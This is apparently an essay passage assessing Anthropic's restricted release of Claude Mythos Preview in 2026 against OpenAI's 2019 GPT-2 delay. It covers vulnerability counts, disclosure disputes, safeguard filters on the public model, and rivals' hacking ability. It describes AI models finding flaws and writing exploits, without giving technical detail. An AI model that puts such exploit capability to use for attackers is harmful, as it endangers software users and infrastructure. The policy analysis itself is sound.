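By 22 May, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

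Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Fixes took about two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's procedure, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, commits the company to agreeing on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports.

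Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Most of the open-source flaws it had reported were probably still unfixed, so the release depended more on safeguards than on repairs. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that filters on the new model, Fable 5, blocked answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity and passed most of those requests to a weaker model. Vetted partners got a separate version, Mythos 5.

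The timing gives critics a reasonable point. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it was confident enough to go ahead. It may have been finishing the safeguards as it wrote, but outsiders had little time to examine them. Marcus complained that Anthropic had simply "tacked some guardrails on". The company had also confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release.

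The US government later issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice on Anthropic's website. By October, Anthropic was offering approved security professionals three tiers of access to models including Mythos 5.1.

### The dispute over the results

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November, they had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including many that no outside firm had reviewed, and knew of 629 fixes.

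Those 629 fixes cover under 2% of the flaws found and about 12% of those reported. In May, about 6% of reported flaws had a fix, based on figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Maintainers were therefore making some progress, but Anthropic was finding flaws much faster than anyone could repair them.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the results are poor. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them added since September. Neither he nor Anthropic explains the gap between 217 and 629. The ledger probably lags behind, since Garrity also found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed. VulnCheck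 sells its own security products, but anyone can repeat his method.

He has a better case for doubting the 94.2% accuracy rate. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. By November, the ledger listed more than 1,600 duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

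Some of the work of checking reports has also moved to maintainers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that in October Anthropic introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers. These maintainers had asked for everything, but a volunteer who has to reject 19 false reports to find six minor flaws may regret that choice.

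Garrity reports that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws, or about 0.5%. For all vulnerabilities published in 2026, the figure is about 1.4%, or 1,363 of 100,000, according to a VulnCheck colleague quoted in CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026). Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers got to them, which was the purpose of the project. The number also covers only flaws that Anthropic found and reported, so it doesn't show what attackers would have found if they had been able to run the model themselves.

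The duplicates are better evidence of what would have happened without Project Glasswing, because somebody else would have dealt with those flaws anyway. In June, VulnCheck had already noticed several fixes that predated Anthropic's reports and so don't count as benefits of the project. One was for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where the security company AISLE had found the flaw first.

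Publicly available models also helped defenders. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times the number of open-source fixes that Anthropic counted by November. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to companies repairing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers. These fixes weaken the claim that defenders needed Mythos Preview in particular. They also weaken the complaint that withholding it left everyone else defenceless, since the main thing the public models lacked was the ability to write exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do.

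### How soon others caught up

In April, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told Wired that such abilities might be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

At least one rival was close much earlier. The AI Security Institute's results in mid-May showed that both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had far exceeded the previous trend in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview, announced only about five weeks before, was still ahead of GPT-5.5.

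In October, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. One of the flaws let an attacker take over the computer running a site. thezvi's *The Hackening* (2026) describes another team that found the same flaw with little more than an instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities. Amazon reported that attackers were using it by 17 October, four days before its public disclosure. Nobody has established whether the attackers found it with AI, but within about six months others had the ability Anthropic had worried about.

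So many serious flaws came to light that month that security staff named it "Black October". In November, disruptions hit American air travel, Microsoft's email service and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Experts told CNA that a rush of emergency repairs, often made without full testing, was probably a major factor. But Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that officials had publicly tied only one outage to AI, in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Microsoft said its disruption was unrelated to AI or hacking.

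If hurried repairs did cause outages, then finding flaws faster than people can safely fix them can do harm even without an attacker. Project Glasswing may be partly responsible, but several companies' models were finding flaws by then, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

### The two cases side by side

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Samples that alarmed staff, later surveys of how credible the text was | Working exploits, confirmed flaws in major software, tests by a government institute |
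| Time until others had similar models | About six months to a public replica | About five weeks to a close rival, about six months to critical flaws found with a rival's model |
| What the developer withheld | Weights of the larger versions, training text and training code | General access to the model |
| Benefit to defenders | Samples for building detectors, but little misuse to detect | More than 10,000 serious flaws found by partners, and at least several hundred fixed |
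| Precedent | Several developers held models back for some months, then the practice faded | OpenAI and Google restricted early access to new models within six months, for reasons that may be their own |
| Procedures | Template contract, forum monitoring, model card | Disclosure policy, tiers of vetted access, filters on requests |

Anthropic's decision very probably avoided more harm than the GPT-2 decision did. Hardly anyone seems to have wanted to misuse GPT-2, but many people want to hack. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, which is about $86 billion over nine weeks. No one has measured how much general access to Mythos Preview without safeguards would have added to that, but if it had added even a tenth of one percent (an invented figure), the extra damage would have been about $86 million.

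It's too early to say much about whether Anthropic's restraint set a norm. The Decoder suggested in April that OpenAI's next strong model would show whether one was forming. OpenAI later gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's hacking abilities, which is consistent with a norm. But OpenAI was also following its own Preparedness Framework, and might have done the same if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone.

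Preparation is easier to establish for Claude Mythos Preview than for GPT-2, because Anthropic put what it built to use within months. Its programme for vetting security professionals began by May, and in October the company expanded it and moved the Glasswing partners into it. This shows that Anthropic kept its procedures in use, though not that they are good enough. OpenAI is not known to have used its GPT-2 contract again.

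The drawbacks were larger too. Only about 50 organizations had access for the first eight weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that power, water and healthcare were poorly represented among them, although an attack on a hospital or a water company can do great damage. Maintainers had to deal with thousands of reports. Marcus suspects a sales pitch, and Garrity also wondered whether the project was mostly marketing. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release creates buzz but wrote of Mythos Preview, "in this case I expect their caution is warranted".

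Given what Anthropic knew in April, he was right. It had a model that could write attacks on widely used software, a long list of unfixed flaws, and good reason to expect rivals to catch up. Waiting a few months while defenders got started was reasonable even if it set no example and taught the company nothing. OpenAI's 2019 decision is much harder to defend that way. Its defenders have to show that the practice it gave and the example it set reduced the chance of later mistakes by more than the false alarm raised it, and nobody has measured that net effect.

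### Did the experience of 2019 shape the decision of 2026?

If Anthropic's leaders learned how to handle Mythos Preview from GPT-2's nine-month delay, some of the benefit of Project Glasswing should be credited to that delay. Even a small contribution could be enough to justify it, according to the break-even calculation.

Clark and Amodei had both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic by then. The Decoder reports that Clark became Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit in March 2026. The day before the Glasswing announcement, he wrote in his newsletter that attackers can easily use an AI that is good at finding flaws for defenders. But the overlap in staff is equally consistent with a lesson learned and with the publicity trick that Marcus alleges, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

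The Decoder also quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at the chip company NVIDIA, who said in 2019 that GPT-2's staged release wasn't very useful in itself but might set a precedent for future projects. But according to The Decoder, the industry discarded that precedent and released models with safeguards instead. If so, Anthropic returned to an abandoned idea, and may have done so because of Mythos Preview's capabilities rather than anything OpenAI did seven years earlier.

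Anthropic didn't mention GPT-2 in its April announcement or its May and June updates. It drew instead on a custom from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually give the maintainer 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. That custom is much older than GPT-2 and explains most of how Project Glasswing works.

Anthropic avoided two of the mistakes that Clark admitted in his 2024 retrospective by running many experiments and testing what engineers without security training could do. It may have learned this from GPT-2, but a company whose model had just written 181 exploits would probably have tested it thoroughly anyway. Neither Anthropic nor The Decoder gives direct evidence that the 2019 experience influenced the decision. A memo from early 2026 that cited GPT-2, or an interview with someone who took part in both decisions, would be much better evidence than the overlap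 in staff.
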